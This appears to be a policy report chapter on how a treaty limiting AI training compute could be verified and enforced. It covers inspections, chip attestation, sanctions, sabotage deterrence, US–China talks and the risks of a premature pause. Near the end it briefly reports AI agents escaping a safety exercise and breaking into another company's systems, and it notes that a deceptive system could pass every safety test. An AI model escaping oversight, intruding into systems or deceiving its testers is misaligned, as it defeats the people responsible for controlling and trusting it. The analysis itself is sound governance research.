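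To check a declaration, inspectors could choose random parts of a training run and repeat them. If the model changes as the company said it would, the declaration is probably true. Computer scientists have found ways to make false records that pass simple versions of this test, so inspectors would need additional tests. They would also have to repeat the training on computers that both sides trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together.

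Power meters could help find undeclared work. Inspectors would measure how much electricity the chips used and estimate how much the declared work needed. Operators would have to explain a large difference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that operators could attach meters to existing chips, and that a meter can't reveal the details of the computation. But meters are imprecise. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s were wrong by 5%, 5,000 chips' work could go undetected. Those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under five days and 10^26 in about 15 months.

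Network taps would provide more detail by recording a sample of the data that passes between chips. Baker and colleagues think taps could show whether a cluster had done only the work its operator declared. But a tap with access to all the traffic would require new versions of the parts that connect the chips. A simpler tap, placed further away, would have access to less of the traffic and could only supplement the repeated training runs.

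The most complete record would come from the chips themselves. A chip could be designed to start only if its basic software is approved, and to sign a certificate stating which code and data it used, which is called attestation. Some current chips have parts of this technology, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that it would withstand a hostile government that owned the chips and could take them apart. Intel counted 55 weaknesses that researchers found in its own and AMD's comparable security features during 2024.

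The technical methods in Baker and colleagues' report are meant for work that uses thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for two months would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24. Some of these methods could miss a violation just above that ceiling, so the treaty would depend much more on inspectors inside the data centres than one with a ceiling of 10^26 would.

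### What checking costs and reveals

The methods that are most ready for use are also the most intrusive. This comparison draws on Baker and colleagues and on Scher and Thiergart, who estimated readiness in 2024 and 2025.

| Method | How ready it is | Main cost | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Usable now | Foreign access to data centres | Where the chips are, how many there are and how the site works |
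| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Rewards and protection for staff | Anything the staff reveal |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Less freedom in how owners use the chips | Layout of the hardware, but no code |
| Power meters | Simple devices, but unproven analysis | One device per chip, or fewer with larger errors | Patterns of energy use |
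| Repeated training runs | Needs better tests and a trusted data centre | Building and guarding that data centre | Models, data and code, unless the data centre keeps them secret |
| Network taps | Full version needs new hardware | Up to one device per chip | Data passing between chips |
| Attestation by the chip | Existing chips probably too easy to defeat | Possibly replacing millions of chips | Code and data, or only a pass or fail |

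Baker and colleagues estimated that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing all 20.2 million frontier AI chips would cost about $600 billion. Governments would probably avoid much of that cost by adding devices to existing chips or waiting until companies bought new chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could develop a secure processor to sit beside each chip in one to two years, and that making and installing these processors would take about another year.

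Research funding has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants during 2024 for one of the main approaches, and another $2 million to $10 million for hardware methods that was announced in 2025. More money would not guarantee success, but so little work has been done that it is hard to tell which obstacles are fundamental and which have been neglected.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to inspections than money. A company's most valuable property is its model's weights, which a thief could copy in minutes. Inspectors could run an agreed test inside a sealed computer that reports only whether the model passed. This would assure the company that almost no information could leave and the inspectors that nobody had altered the test. But both would have to trust the computer, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board does not expect the confidentiality features in current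 chips to resist every government.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear forces. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, each side let the other's inspectors into its missile bases. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can accept invasive checks even when they deeply distrust each other. Baker and colleagues write that the hosts accompanied nuclear inspectors at all times, and that the two governments told each other where their bases were, even though an enemy could have used the information to choose targets.

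START was easier to verify in some respects than limits on AI would be. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, whereas there are more than 20 million frontier AI chips. Any missile above the limit was a violation, so inspectors mainly had to count. An AI chip at a declared site is legal, but its owner can switch it from permitted to forbidden work between two visits, so inspectors need to monitor it constantly. Nuclear inspectors could also count missiles without learning how to build a warhead, while AI inspectors may have to examine what the owner wants to hide.

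Checking that chips are switched off would be the nearest equivalent to counting missiles. The 2025 draft allows for this where inspectors can't confirm what the chips are doing. The check needs no new technology and reveals no code, but the owner loses all use of the hardware. Governments might accept it for a few disputed sites or for a short time. Switching off every AI chip for years would end the existing services that the draft is meant to preserve.

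### When a dangerous model already exists

All these methods become less useful once someone has trained a model that is too dangerous to run. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a few chips are enough to run it. The 2025 draft leaves a cluster of sixteen H100s uninspected. Together, those chips have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model, the size of the largest open models.

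Inspectors would then have to find and monitor clusters far too small for satellites to detect. They would also have to check inference, which the draft otherwise allows. At large data centres, they could require chips to run only approved models, or look for forbidden work such as AI research. Any small cluster they missed could still run the dangerous model, though a few chips could run only a small number of copies at once.

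Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because other copies may remain. During training, developers spread a model over different chips and save versions of it along the way. A thief may have taken a copy, or the developer may have kept one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, since even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Inspectors can confirm that a particular disk is empty, but not that there are no copies elsewhere.

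If the developer had kept the model inside one secure data centre, inspectors could guard the building and monitor everything that left it. Scher and Thiergart consider this a promising way to control a model that people still want to use, but it would not help if a copy had already left. If the developer had published the model, thousands of people might have downloaded it. Controlling the chips could limit how many copies they ran, but they would still have the model.

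A compute ceiling is therefore much easier to enforce before anyone trains a dangerous model than afterwards. A later treaty would need separate rules for existing models, including who may hold them, where they may run and how long inspectors must keep looking for copies.

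## Responding to violations and to countries that stay outside

When inspectors find that a company is conducting a forbidden training run, its government can stop the run by sending in officials, going to court and, if necessary, cutting off the electricity. No higher authority has those powers over a government that commits a violation, so other countries can only penalize the violation or attack the project.

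### Stopping a company at home

The 2025 treaty draft by Scher and colleagues leaves most domestic enforcement to each country. Every government would create or empower an agency to punish banned research, and would halt any training run it discovers above the thresholds. The run could resume only if the treaty's technical body approved.

The halt has to come before the trial, because a hidden cluster could reach the draft's ceiling within weeks and lawsuits take much longer. American mine-safety law offers a precedent, since an inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out at once and the company can challenge the order afterwards. A mistaken halt would waste time and leave expensive chips idle, but the developer could usually restart the training run from the last saved version of the model.

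The facts a regulator must show in court depend on the kind of limit. For a compute ceiling, it would have to show how much computation the run had used or was going to use, with evidence such as chip counts, electricity records and the developer's code. Before granting a preliminary injunction, an American judge normally considers whether the government is likely to win, whether waiting would do irreparable harm, how the order would affect each side, and the public interest. Prison sentences like those in the Sanders–Casar bill require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A legislature could make early intervention easier by allowing a temporary halt to any undeclared run on a large cluster, whatever its eventual size.

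It is harder to prove that a model is dangerous than to prove how much computation was used to train it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. But they accept that evaluators can't yet certify a system as safe, and that a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti, whom they cite, suggests a randomised trial to test whether non-experts could make one with a model's help. Such a trial might convince a judge, but it would probably take months. Miotti would instead require developers to provide evidence of safety, so that a regulator could stop a run without first proving it dangerous.

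Governments can sometimes act without going to court first. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models.

### A council that cannot outvote its members

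No court can force a great power to comply. The International Court of Justice can rule only on states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto enforcement by the UN Security Council. In 1986, after the court ruled against it in a case brought by Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

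The 2025 draft therefore relies on the great powers to police each other. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, though others could join later. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because no agreement could work without them and because a small council can change the rules quickly.

After a complaint, the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the complaining country could ask the council for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

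But the council would need consensus for all these decisions, including whether to inspect. China could block an inspection in China, and the United States could block a finding that an American laboratory had cheated. The procedure would work poorly against these two countries, which are the most able to build a forbidden system, though it would work well against a smaller member that both disliked or distrusted.

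The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their inspections, has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. In a council of two, that rule would let either country demand an inspection of the other. The host could still refuse entry, but its refusal would be public and would itself be evidence. Even this rule may not get governments to act, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

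### From sanctions to sabotage

If complaints and inspections fail, the 2025 draft allows increasingly forceful responses.

| Response | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Complaint, explanation, challenge inspection | The United States or China can block the inspection |
| Sanctions | Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans | Slow, and weaker against a large economy |
| Export controls | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment | The country keeps the chips it already has |
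| Disruption | Cyberattacks, seizure of chips, strikes on data centres | May start a war |

From the beginning, members would use export controls to deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They would offer new members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted work. The controls could work against most countries because so few companies can make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that, without enforcement elsewhere, a deal between the United States and China would hold only until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

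Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could similarly declare itself bound by an AI agreement. The nuclear treaty has 191 parties, but it did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel from building nuclear weapons outside it, or North Korea from building them after joining and then leaving. Scher and colleagues think that a single such failure with superintelligence could be fatal.

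The last step would let any member act alone, without the council's prior approval, if it had "credible evidence" that someone was building superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The target could be a country that had never signed. The attacker would have to try other measures first unless time was short, state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and avoid occupying territory or changing the regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

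A country outside the agreement would not have made such a promise, and a member might break it after an attack on its soil. The legal basis for using force is also disputable. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and governments have long disagreed about whether it permits force against a threat that has not yet materialised.

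The trigger is too broad as well. Under the draft, any unauthorised training above its limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, even a fairly cheap run just over the ceiling. The response would still have to be "necessary and proportionate", but the attacker would judge this first and the council would review it later. The draft could reduce the danger by reserving force for runs far above the ceiling and requiring lesser measures for the rest.

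Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for disruption, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They caution that a precedent shows what governments are willing to do, not whether it works. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studies Iraq's nuclear history, concluded in 2011 that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor prompted Iraq to start a covert nuclear weapons programme. An attack on a data centre could likewise push the remaining developers into smaller sites, which are the hardest for inspectors to find.

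### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that rival countries could restrain each other without an agreement. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No country would try to gain dominance through AI, because each would know that others would sabotage the attempt.

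A rival could begin by spying on a training run and covertly interfering with it. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and eventually bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to a wider war.

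The proposal avoids the deadlocked council because nobody has to vote. But it requires a government to judge from outside how close its rival is to success. Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, noting that rivals would be much less sure than nuclear planners about when to act and whether an attack would succeed. A country can see a missile launch and retaliate after it, whereas an AI project looks much the same from a satellite whether it is a month or five years from superintelligence. Once the project succeeds, retaliation may be impossible.

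A government may therefore act too late if it waits for certainty, but if it acts early it may bomb a data centre that was serving customers. Even a well-timed strike might achieve little if the developer had copied the model elsewhere. Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND worried about escalation, because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons and an attack on the territory of either could start a war.

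A treaty would make deterrence less dangerous by setting an agreed line and some way to check whether a country had crossed it. Deterrence would give the United States and China a reason to obey the treaty when either could block the council. This is why Scher and colleagues explicitly include military action in their draft, although many treaties leave it implicit.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a country gains G if it cheats without anyone noticing in time, and loses C if someone does notice. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)G − *p*C on average. If complying is worth nothing either way, it is the better choice when

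*p* > G / (G + C).

With G = 10 and C = 5, the chance of detection has to exceed two-thirds to deter cheating. If the penalty C rises to 40, the chance only has to exceed one-fifth. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for imperfect inspection if the potential cheater believes other countries will impose them.

The chance of detection also depends on how long the violation lasts. If inspectors and spies have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project each month, they have a 27% chance of finding it within three months and a 69% chance within eleven. With a penalty of 40, a country that cheats loses on average even if the project takes only three months. With a penalty of 5, it gains on average if the project takes ten months or less.

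The prospect of a decisive lead makes G very large. The first country to control a superintelligence might gain military and economic power that no other country could match. If G were 1,000 and the penalty stayed at 40, the chance of detection would have to exceed 96% to deter a violation. The penalty might also shrink, since a country that had already won would have little to fear from sanctions. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has similarly warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

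But G is large only for a government that expects to control what it builds. Suppose success is worth 1,000 and the project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader considers the catastrophe nine times as bad as success is good, the expected gain and loss cancel out, and cheating is worth nothing even if it would go undetected. Scher and colleagues expect governments to keep an agreement mainly because they would come to see the race as one that everybody loses. Evidence of the danger could improve compliance as much as better inspection, though it would have to persuade leaders on both sides.

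The simple formula leaves out the risk of wrongly punishing a country that obeys, which matters more as the penalty grows. If the chance of this is *f*, the chance of detecting a real violation has to exceed (G + *f*C) / (G + C). With G = 10, C = 40 and *f* = 10%, the required chance of detection rises from 20% to 28%. If the penalty is a military strike, even a small *f* could be intolerable to a country that is keeping the rules.

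### If the United States stopped alone

Opponents of an American limit often say that China would take the lead. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

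These figures compare models that companies have announced or released, so the gap between the best systems in each country could be larger. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026. The figures also describe how long China would take to reach today's American frontier, and superintelligence may be much further away. Past that point, Chinese laboratories would have to advance without newer American models to learn from, and probably with far fewer chips than American companies have.

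An American pause of a few months would therefore risk most of the country's lead but probably not put it far behind. A pause of several years would very likely give China the lead, unless China paused too. So the argument about rivals is strong against a long national ban, but much weaker against a short one or a national law that takes effect only when other countries adopt the same limit.

Anthropic made a conditional offer of this kind on 4 June 2026. It said it would "expect" to slow down or stop for a while if there were systems for verifying a pause and its closest competitors verifiably did the same. It thought that stopping alone would change which company led but accomplish much less than a joint pause. The offer requires little of Anthropic until such verification exists, and "expect" is weaker than a promise. But the offer is more specific than general support for slowing down,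 and a government that built the verification could hold the company to it.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days before publishing its proposal, shortly after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the proposal, Anthropic released two powerful new models. The Fudan researchers suspected that talk of danger also served to advertise the company's technical lead. The release doesn't contradict an offer to pause only if others do, and a company can have a commercial motive for saying something true. But the share filing and the release help explain why a rival would want proof before it stopped.

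Their other objections would apply whoever proposed the pause. They argue that AI would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated, and that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers would remain outside any deal between large companies. They also point out that in May the Pentagon agreed with eight technology firms to put advanced AI on its classified networks, where foreign inspectors are least likely to be welcome. They think no state wants to restrict itself, and that a pause based on corporate consensus could become "a rhetorical tool in state competition". This is academic opinion, not Chinese government policy, but it closely resembles what American sceptics say about China.

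### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI more often in 2026. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, and Xi Jinping came to Washington in September. A few days before Xi's visit, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

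Both governments then announced a continuing dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about banning superintelligence.

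China's stated position emphasises cooperation and human control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the September talks, Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) gives Beijing's description of the talks from a few days later. None of these statements offers to accept a ceiling on Chinese training runs or admit inspectors.

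The United States is willing to cooperate with China on AI in limited ways, but openly intends to stay ahead. In a speech on 10 November, before the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan for the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

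An incident channel could still help enforce a limit later. A government that detected a suspicious cyberattack or an unexplained surge in computing could ask about it before deciding whether to retaliate, which would make a mistaken strike less likely. Shared testing methods could eventually help the two sides agree on what counts as a dangerous model, but neither measure would show how many chips the other side has.

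Chips are also where American and Chinese interests clash most directly. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Stanciuc reports that it kept those export controls out of the September proposal. The 2025 draft would require the two governments to jointly impose such controls on countries that refused to join, and to let each other's inspectors count the chips each already has.

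## Deciding when: how a limit imposed too early could backfire

A government that wants a hard limit could impose one now, with today's partial institutions, or wait until it can run one properly. Many people who favour waiting think superintelligence could kill everyone, and they fear that a premature limit would increase that danger or waste the best chance to reduce it.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several of them came up in a 2023 debate among AI safety researchers and activists, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought*. Everyone in the debate considered AI dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would help. Nobody defended the six-month pause requested in the open letter of March 2023, although many of the participants had signed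 it.

### Work that continues elsewhere

A country can enforce a limit only on people its courts and police can reach. In 2023 Nora Belrose, whose doubts about research bans came up earlier, warned that some laboratories might carry on illegally by using chips in other countries over the internet. In her scenario, the researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with foreign laboratories, often remotely, and governments without a limit would encourage AI investment to get ahead. Less careful people would then be doing the work that continued.

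Suppose that a careful laboratory has a 70% chance of building superintelligence first, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. A careless rival has a 30% chance of being first, and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is 16%. A limit that stops only the careful laboratory raises the risk to 30%, though it may give safety researchers more time. If their work cuts the remaining risk by 5% a year, the rival would have to take about 12 years to build superintelligence for the risk to fall back to 16%. If their work cuts it by 10% a year, the rival would have to take about six.

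A determined country can keep working on a restricted technology, as China did under American export controls. Muhammad Amir recalls in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026) that within a year of tighter controls, China's SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. The controls were meant to block such chips. But making phone chips is much easier than supplying the tens of thousands of AI chips that frontier training requires, so the example doesn't show that a forbidden frontier project could simply move abroad.

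Supporters of a limit rely on this difference, since governments could deny AI chips to countries that refuse to join. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim proposed export restrictions against countries that neither cooperated with the regulators nor set up their own. This is a good reply as long as dangerous training needs a large cluster, but it weakens as methods improve and other countries learn to make chips.

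A limit could also push AI work into the military. A legislature that fears falling behind China may exempt national security, so companies could continue forbidden projects only under defence contracts. Governments would then classify work that outside testers and journalists could previously examine. Bostrom expects this shift to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and a greater risk that a small group could use AI to seize power.

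Drafters can leave out the military exemption, as Miotti did in his 2023 treaty proposal. Bostrom accepts that a well-verified international ban on all frontier development might avoid the shift to military work. But inspectors would then need access to secret military bases. A national law without an exemption would be simpler, but the government would have to police its own armed forces.

### A pause that seems pointless

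Suppose a government freezes AI training for two years and no disaster follows. The public can't tell whether the freeze prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one, but people notice delayed products and lost investment. When someone is later close to building a dangerous system, legislators who defended the first freeze may not want to propose another.

The pause requested in 2023 could easily have backfired. According to Alexander, most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training runs anyway. A six-month pause would have changed little, and opponents could have cited it for years as proof that pauses don't work.

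Bostrom thinks even an unsuccessful campaign could have this effect. If people call for a pause, governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows, the next warning may carry less weight. The failed letter of 2023 clearly didn't use up the willingness to pause, because support for a limit grew afterwards even though nobody had paused and no catastrophe had followed. That is evidence against Bostrom's view, but it tells us less about a pause that takes effect and costs people money.

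Some supporters concede that a pause in 2023 might have looked pointless in hindsight, but think that one in 2026 would not, because AI agents have since escaped from a safety exercise and broken into another company's systems. Their argument depends on the public connecting the limit with a danger it can see, so it is stronger for a limit that responds to a serious incident than for one based on a forecast.

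Campaigning for a limit can do other damage before any limit exists. Bostrom fears that it could polarise opinion, radicalise some people into violence and draw governments' attention to the strategic value of AI. AI companies might also band together, play down the risks and give their safety researchers less money and influence. But he notes that a failed campaign could increase funding for safety research, because governments and companies may see this as an acceptable alternative to a pause.

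### Weak rules and powerful companies

A demand for a ban can end in a law that adds paperwork but doesn't reduce the danger. To get a majority, legislators replace the ban with reporting requirements. Officials ask for documents because documents are easy to check, and companies assign their safety staff to write them. Politicians may then believe they have dealt with the problem. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warned in 2023 that alarm about generative AI could push legislators into passing hasty rules. Belrose expected companies to exploit the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently.

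This partly happened to New York's RAISE Act. Legislators removed its ban on deploying the most dangerous models, leaving mainly duties to report. The incident reports may still be useful, but the act no longer stops developers from deploying those models.

Alexander argues that regulation usually errs the other way, preventing bad things but also many good ones. He cites American drug approval, housing permits in San Francisco and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The nuclear example is weaker than he suggests, because a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, four years after the commission began work. His general point is sound for agencies that must approve something before it can go ahead, but it doesn't apply to an office that can only collect reports.

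Opponents sometimes predict both that a limit will be too weak to matter and that it will be so strict that it stops progress. A rule could turn out either way, but not both at once. A legislator can often tell which is more likely by checking whether the agency can refuse approval and what happens if it doesn't act.

Large companies may also shape the rules for their own benefit. They employ most of the people who understand frontier training, so legislators depend on their advice about definitions and thresholds. Compliance would also cost them a much smaller share of their revenue than it would cost a start-up. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was attacking its role in state regulation, not a proposal for a ban.

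A hard limit could protect established companies even if they had no part in writing it. The 2025 treaty draft would let OpenAI keep selling GPT-6 Astra but forbid a start-up from using as much compute on a rival model.

A compute ceiling would also stop the largest companies from training more powerful models, which is what they most want to do and what few others can afford. They would gain overall only if protection for their existing models is worth more to them than the right to build better ones. A drafter could shrink their advantage by requiring them to license existing models to competitors, but some supporters of a limit would oppose spreading the models more widely.

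### The compute overhang

While a freeze on training lasts, engineers can still design better chips and researchers can find better methods. When the freeze ends, developers can use all these improvements at once. Belrose and Bostrom warn that this compute overhang could make AI more dangerous than steady progress would.

If hardware improves by a factor of *h* each year and algorithms by a factor of *a*, then after *t* years the same budget buys

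(*h* × *a*)^*t*

times as much effective compute. With hardware improving 1.4 times a year and algorithms 3 times, a four-year freeze ends with a jump of 4.2^4, or about 311 times. If limits on research hold algorithmic progress to 1.2 times a year, the jump is about 8 times.

These rates are illustrative. Belrose cited a doubling of chip performance per dollar every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021. Using that rate, about 1.32 times a year, would reduce the larger jump to about 245 times. The threefold rate for algorithms comes from Ho and colleagues and is near the low end of recent estimates. The rate of 1.2 is an assumption about how well a research ban would work. For comparison, Tadepalli estimated about 1.09 for improvements that don't depend on larger training runs.

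| What continues during a four-year freeze | Jump when it ends | Equivalent at the present pace |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware at 1.4× a year, algorithms at 3× | 311× | 25 months of progress |
| Hardware at 1.4×, algorithms at 1.2× | 8× | 9 months |
| No hardware progress, algorithms at 1.2× | 2× | 3 months |

The last column assumes that effective compute is now growing about fifteenfold a year. Four years at that pace would multiply it by about 51,000. So even with a 311-fold jump, AI would be less advanced after the freeze than without one. The danger is that roughly two years of progress could arrive in a single generation of models.

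Belrose thinks such jumps cause most of the risk from AI that pursues the wrong goals. After a jump, researchers may face a system far more capable than anything they have tested, and their older, well-tested models may be too weak to help them correct it.

The calculation holds developers' budgets fixed. If the world's AI computing capacity also kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the available effective compute would grow about 9,600-fold in four years. Capacity is unlikely to grow that fast, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models. But they would still buy some to serve customers, and could use those chips for training as soon as the freeze ended.

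Supporters of a limit can reduce the overhang by also restricting research and chip development, as the 2025 draft does, but a research ban is hard to enforce and may slow safety work. They can also lift the limit in stages, so that developers use the improvements gradually, but this requires a regulator that can resist pressure to hurry. Belrose expected that pressure to grow as countries outside the pause caught up.

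Another option is to set a compute ceiling at today's frontier instead of freezing training. Developers would then use better algorithms as they appeared, so when the ceiling was lifted, only the hardware gain of about 3.8 times would be left to use. But by then, better algorithms would already have given the best permitted models the equivalent of 81 times more compute. Much of the progress the limit was meant to prevent would have happened while it was in force.

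### Powers that grow and bans that never end

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*) argued in 2023 that enforcement has to become more intrusive as dangerous training gets cheaper, until inspectors have to check home computers. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made computing hardware eleven times as expensive, hardware progress would undo the increase in about a decade. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the cost of reaching a given ability would return to its pre-ban level in less than two years.

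Tax havens have survived repeated attempts to eliminate them because each gains so much by not cooperating. Matthew Barnett compares them to countries that would refuse to join a limit on AI, where the gains could be much larger. He concludes that keeping a limit for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, and that the distrust and corruption it created could outlast the limit.

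Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, raised a different problem with the 2025 statement on superintelligence. He argued that nobody can prove a superintelligent system is safe without building one, so governments would need to authorise some institution to build it. That institution could end up with sole control of the most powerful technology in the world. The objection is strong against a ban that ends only when safety is proven, but it doesn't apply to a limit with a fixed end date.

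Alexander considers the worry about world dictatorship "silly". He argues that treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or because they don't work, and that even people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban that interfered with their laptops. Manheim adds that no arms treaty has led to global tyranny. Their replies are convincing for the first years of a limit, when it affects only large data centres. But Alexander's point about laptops implies that the limit would fail in later years. If people refuse to let inspectors into their homes, those who ignore the law could train dangerous models there while responsible companies remained bound by it.

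A limit may also outlast the reasons for it. Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. He suggested that governments could ban AI openly, keep extending a temporary pause or set safety requirements that nobody can meet. He added that people who fear for their jobs might defend the ban after the safety problem had been solved.

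A temporary limit could stay in place if developers must prove that a new system is safe. They may never succeed, because a deceptive system could appear safe in every test. Because of the overhang, a longer freeze would also lead to a larger jump when it ended, giving officials more reason to extend it again. Bostrom suggests that people may also put off a risky launch each time the date arrives, much as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water.

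Opponents of a permanent limit regard this as a catastrophe in itself. About 62 million people die every year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could eventually prevent most of those deaths. Alexander guesses that AI has about a 20% chance of destroying the world. Without AI, he guesses there is a greater than 50% chance that engineered diseases or social collapse will leave humanity dead or in serious decline within a century. He also thinks a short, well-designed pause could considerably improve the chance that AI goes well, and he doesn't use his guesses to argue for building AI as fast as possible.

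Most participants in the 2023 debate thought a pause would have to be temporary, because technology would eventually make it unenforceable. Manheim doubted that governments would keep a policy they all considered irrelevant. But a law can survive long after it stops working, especially if it continues until a new majority ends it, like the data-centre freeze in S. 4214. A limit that expired unless legislators renewed it would be less likely to become permanent, but it might end while the danger remained.

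Some supporters would accept a very long ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who think superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. If they are right about the danger, ending a ban too soon would be a much worse mistake than keeping it too long. People who put the risk at 5% or 10% have more reason to worry that a ban would become permanent.

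### What a competent institution would change

Many critics would wait for a capable institution before imposing a limit. Such an institution would prevent some of these harms, but others would remain and a few would get worse.

| Harm | Effect of a competent institution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork without safety | Largely prevents it | Skilled staff can inspect and test, as well as collect documents |
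| A pause that seems pointless | Reduces it | Staff can base the limit on published evidence of danger |
| Sudden jump at the end | Reduces it | Officials can lift the limit in stages |
| Rules that favour large companies | Could reduce or worsen it | Independent experts help, but companies may supply the staff |
| Work in countries outside the limit | Reduces it little | A national regulator has no authority abroad |
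| Backlash against the campaign | Doesn't prevent it | The backlash begins before the institution exists |
| Lost medical and other benefits | Doesn't prevent it | Competent enforcement still delays new models |
| Concentrated power | Worsens it | A few officials decide who may build advanced AI |
| A ban that never ends | Worsens it | Effective enforcement leaves nowhere for development to continue |

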